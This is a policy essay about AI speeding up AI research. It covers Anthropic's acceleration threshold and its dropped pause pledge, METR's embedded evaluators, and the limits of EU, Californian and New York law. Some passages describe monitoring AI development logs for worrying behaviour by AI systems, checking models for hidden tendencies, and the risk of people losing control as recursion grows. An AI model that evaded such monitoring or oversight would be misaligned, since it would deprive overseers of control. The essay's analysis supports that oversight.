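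Between countries, a slowdown also depends on whether each can check what the other is doing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between the United States and China would leave less time for alignment research, encourage secrecy and make it harder for the two to cooperate on safety. Officials who could not accept falling behind might then accept a 10% or higher risk of losing control of AI. If so, a country that refuses to slow down because it distrusts its rival helps make that rival less trustworthy.

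### Faster while asking for restraint

Amodei published his September essay while METR was at Anthropic, measuring a pace of progress that had roughly doubled. Critics could reasonably ask why Anthropic did not slow down first. But METR's comparison covers the year from October 2025, almost all of it before the essay, so it cannot show whether Anthropic changed course afterwards. A company can also, without contradicting itself, want everyone to slow down but refuse to do so alone, like each player in a prisoner's dilemma. This is why Amodei asked for federal law to bind every developer in his November essay.

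If AI is causing most of the acceleration, a company speeds up without deciding to. To keep to last year's pace, it would have to use the new tools less, give them less compute or move people to other work. Anthropic began moving people to other work in the autumn. Amodei has said the company will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January. If a rival has released a clearly better model by then, Anthropic's decision about the delay will be better evidence of how it acts under competition than any of the pauses in 2026.

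## Company thresholds and laws against the speed of change

A developer that plans to slow down only when necessary needs a rule for deciding when that is. The leading AI companies have written their own rules, and the European Union and some American states have passed laws on advanced AI. In November 2026, Anthropic determined that it had met its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration. Its policy did not automatically require it to stop, and neither California's law nor New York's lets an official order a halt.

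### Too early or too late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that it is hard to change. When cars were new, for example, a British royal commission thought their worst effect was the dust from unsurfaced roads. Decades later, worse problems were obvious, but people had built suburbs around driving.

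Legal scholars describe a related difficulty, the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than the law. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers were still negotiating the act when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they had to add a chapter on such models.

Acceleration makes both problems worse, because it also shortens the period in which a technology is understood but still easy to change.

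In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) argues that research on AI risks could take decades to mature, so companies should adopt rough rules early and revise them often. His main example is the if-then commitment, in which a developer promises to apply certain safeguards if its models reach a certain capability. He compares these commitments to the first version of a software product, which a company releases with known gaps and then improves. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, whose policy is the best-known commitment of this kind. However, a company that is free to revise its rules can also weaken them.

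### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to meet the threshold for automated research. One is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is a dramatic acceleration, which has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
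- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for much of the doubling, rather than more staff or computers.
- If the trend continues, it will probably lead to even greater acceleration.

The policy illustrates a doubled rate of progress with a company whose training compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold improvement. The company would have to achieve two normal years of improvement, a factor of 9 × 9 = 81, in one year. This would take more than doubling the productivity of its researchers.

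According to Anthropic (2026), readers of version 3.0 could not tell whether the threshold's definition referred to the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers, so the company clarified this in April. In July it added that the threshold is not met when AI only offsets a slowdown, because nothing then suggests that progress will speed up in future. For example, ideas might become so much harder to find that progress would have slowed by half, but AI keeps it at the old pace. Progress would then be twice as fast as it would be without AI, but this would not meet the threshold.

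This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect the start of an intelligence explosion. But a company in that position would still depend on AI for half its progress, and its staff could lose track of how the work was done. Anthropic still covers that danger after the July change, because it has a separate threshold for AI systems that it relies on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets.

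### What the threshold requires

Once Anthropic meets the threshold, it plans to finish ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers and to keep logs of all critical AI development. AI systems will search these logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by people or other AI systems. The company will also examine its models for hidden tendencies, and it intends its own testers to become better at getting past the models' safeguards than all the outsiders who do so for rewards. It will publish reports on this work, reviewed by at least one independent expert.

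The policy also recommends much more demanding standards for the whole industry. Every developer at this level should be able to argue convincingly that even teams backed by the most powerful states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. The same should hold for its own employees, including the chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting these standards alone.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether development continues. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust must approve the decision if it depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models are just as dangerous.

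The trust elects most of the board, but the founders keep a great deal of power. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that under the structure proposed for the share offering, the seven founders together would control 50.1% of votes on general shareholder matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, says the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. *Anthropic Risk Report*, also by thezvi, notes that since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an outside review of any risk report, but that it had not done so for the August report.

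### The dropped pledge to pause

The March 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was stricter than the current one. The company described it as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic would have had to wait until those safeguards were ready, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge.

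Anthropic now commits to delaying development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. Anthropic will then delay until its own are at least as good. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases but does not promise to.

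The first commitment would do little in a close race, which is when the 2013 race model predicts that developers will take the fewest precautions. The second would help if all the leading developers were careful, but one careless developer would release Anthropic from it.

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if it stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. The article accepts this reasoning but calls it worrying that Anthropic abandoned the industry's firmest promise once it became a competitive disadvantage.

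Anthropic had dropped an earlier promise too. In 2023, it committed to defining its fourth level of safety measures before any of its models needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under the third level before fully meeting this commitment. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one did define the capabilities that would require the fourth level. Obsolete pointed out that the detailed warning signs promised in 2023 were still missing.

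Some of these changes probably improved the policy, since nobody in 2023 knew which tests would still be useful three years later. But a commitment that a company can change with its own board's approval puts little pressure on its rivals, because they cannot count on it to last.

### How Anthropic came to meet its threshold

In February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It admitted that this ability was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 replaced that threshold with the one for dramatic acceleration.

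By August, the company put its acceleration at less than 2. In September, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5, according to thezvi. The next statements came in the company's stock-market listing documents, beginning with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) of 26 October. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the relevant paragraph. In the first, Anthropic warned investors that it might not recognize a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had happened before and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold.

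| Date in 2026 | Where Anthropic reported it | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Policy page | Opus 4.6 has not crossed the earlier threshold, but this is hard to rule out |
| August | Risk report | Acceleration is less than 2 |
| September | Documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 | Acceleration is at least 1.5 |
| 2 November | First amendment to the share-offering document | It may imminently meet the threshold |
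| 9 November | Documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though that is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the share-offering document | It has met the threshold |

The last two rows are compatible. Anthropic based its 10 November decision on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, while the previous day's documentation covers one existing model. The policy allows this because the company only has to "observe or expect" a doubling. Anthropic noted that much of the evidence consists of lagging indicators. By the time an acceleration shows up in test scores, the research behind it is months old, so a company that waits for the scores will act late.

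But an expectation is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them, and it had redacted forecasts for future models from METR's report on its pace. METR has given an outside opinion on past acceleration. It thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not, according to Zinner. In November, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought that it had.

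It is also unclear what the decision obliges Anthropic to do. Several of the company's commitments apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold, but Anthropic has not said that any existing model does. One requires a full outside review of any heavily redacted risk report covering such a model. The commitment to delay while in the lead also applies if Anthropic will "imminently" develop one, so it could already be in force if the company had clear evidence that its rivals were well behind. In the filing, Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications and would report further. Twenty days later it postponed training its next flagship model, but it is not clear whether the policy required this.

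Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. American securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to disclose significant risks, and the company can be liable for misleading investors. The public may therefore have learned this safety information because of a law written for shareholders. Anthropic had promised its own report on the subject, so the news would probably have come out anyway, but perhaps later and less directly. A company that is not selling shares would not have had the same reason to disclose it.

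### OpenAI's scale

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has a category for AI that improves AI. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be that models improve by a full generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months.

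OpenAI's High threshold therefore measures uplift, which Anthropic deliberately avoids using as a measure, and OpenAI's Critical threshold partly measures acceleration. The companies' numbers also differ widely. If OpenAI had doubled its pace, it would have reached the factor in Anthropic's threshold but fallen well short of the fivefold speedup that would indicate Critical.

OpenAI's framework requires stronger security at the High threshold and, at Critical, a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The halt is closer to the pledge that Anthropic dropped, but it comes late, because a company whose models improve five times as fast has much less time to work out which safeguards are adequate. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without similar protection.

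### Evaluators with company laptops

Both companies judge for themselves whether they have reached their thresholds. Embedded evaluators are meant to make these judgements easier to check. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access like that of Anthropic's own staff. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the six-person team has company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors.

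Anthropic's employees can talk to METR as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists three exceptions: customer data, information covered by lawyer-client privilege, and details of how the models are built. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require it to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR can say publicly whether it thinks each removal was justified.

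These terms are much better for METR than those of its study of Anthropic's pace, which the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish described as separate, as ETV Bharat reported:

| | Study of acceleration | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Access to staff | About 15 interviews on topics agreed beforehand, and frequent meetings with two researchers | Employees may share information as with a colleague |
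| What Anthropic can withhold from METR | Anything it considers too sensitive | Specified categories |
| What Anthropic can remove from the published report | Anything not already public | Narrow categories agreed beforehand |

Whether the public will learn more about acceleration depends on how broad those categories are. Anthropic still says information about compute and training is too commercially sensitive to publish. If "details of how the models are built" covers the sources of Anthropic's faster progress, METR could again have to leave out its best evidence.

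METR is the only evaluator with this much access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower levels. Evaluators at the middle level can publish without permission but receive less information. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic compares the scheme to banking, where regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison undermines Anthropic's case, because large banks have teams of examiners and established procedures. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. AI could help them read, but then they would depend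 on the kind of system they are there to assess. More importantly, bank examiners work for a regulator that can impose restrictions on the bank, while METR can only publish what it finds and is there because Anthropic invited it.

### What the laws would catch

Governments can impose duties that a company cannot drop by revising a policy. Three laws and one voluntary agreement apply to the most advanced models:

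| | Proposed | Adopted | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 (the Act as a whole) | May 2024 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 |
| White House accord | – | Signed September 2026 | Voluntary |

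The EU needed more than four years to get from a proposal to the first duties for these models, and California needed one.

The EU's law gives officials the most power. Developers must notify the European Commission when training a model takes more than a set amount of compute, and must assess and reduce the most serious risks of their largest models. The Commission can examine a model, fine its developer, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. But the law largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a company could use an unreleased model to speed up its own research for months without the Commission finding out how fast that research was going. The Commission could keep the resulting product out of Europe, but it could not stop an American company from training its next model in the United States.

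California's law comes closest to detecting an acceleration early. Large developers must, by default every three months, send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. If a developer's framework includes a threshold for acceleration, as Anthropic's does, the state could learn from an honest summary that the company was close to it. But the company writes the summary and can leave out the growth rates an official would need to check it. The law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation but does not let anyone order a halt.

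New York's law has similar requirements, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting serious incidents. This deadline would not help to detect a steady doubling of the pace of research, because that is not an incident. The law does not give officials the power to stop development either.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. They promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, who might notice an acceleration if the companies let them see unreleased models. The accord is unenforceable, so nobody can use it to order a halt.

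Most of the duties in each of the three laws apply to a particular model or incident, but acceleration is a trend across many models. METR could distinguish a lasting acceleration from a single jump only because it saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released. A law meant to detect acceleration would need to make companies report such scores regularly, along with their spending on compute and staff, so that officials could tell what was causing it. It would also need to specify in advance what officials could do in response. Otherwise, a legislature might have to pass another law when it had the least time to do so.

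### Weak and strong recursion

Some people who accept that AI is speeding up AI research, such as Dean Ball, oppose rules against it. Ball works at OpenAI but says he speaks only for himself. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he distinguishes weak recursion from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself. Railways carried the materials for laying more railways, and programmers use software to write software. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. Ball thinks this has never happened. He supports laws to ensure that people keep real control over AI companies.

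He accepts METR's findings as good evidence of weak recursion but sees almost no evidence of the strong kind. Those findings cover well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people do most of the specifying, in line with goals set by managers. He worries that fear of strong recursion will lead to bans on the weak kind, which has been normal in AI research for years.

Such a ban would have drawbacks. The same progress that could help someone design a chemical weapon could also produce new materials and medicines. Every leading developer relies on AI for safety work, such as monitoring other AI systems and finding security flaws, so a ban could make AI less safe. It would also be hard to write, since it would have to distinguish forbidden help from ordinary programming tools.

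The distinction between weak and strong recursion helps determine who is in control, but not whether progress is too fast. Ball himself expects that weak recursion could produce faster gains than any so far within about a year, and make the best systems considerably more dangerous. A team that chooses every experiment may still not have time to test the resulting model. The boundary between the two kinds may also be hard to see. Claude leads a growing share of Anthropic's AI research, and there is no particular percentage at which human supervision becomes a formality. A law that applied only to strong recursion might therefore take effect after people had lost the ability to enforce it.

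Even for weak recursion, Ball would require the largest companies to accept embedded evaluators, disclose worrying incidents, maintain good security and undergo audits. These rules would give officials more information about an acceleration but would not slow it. To slow it, a government could set a minimum time for safety testing between model generations, which would limit the feedback loop without forbidding researchers to use AI. This would also delay the medicines and security repairs that Ball hopes for, and developers in countries without the rule could use the time to catch up.
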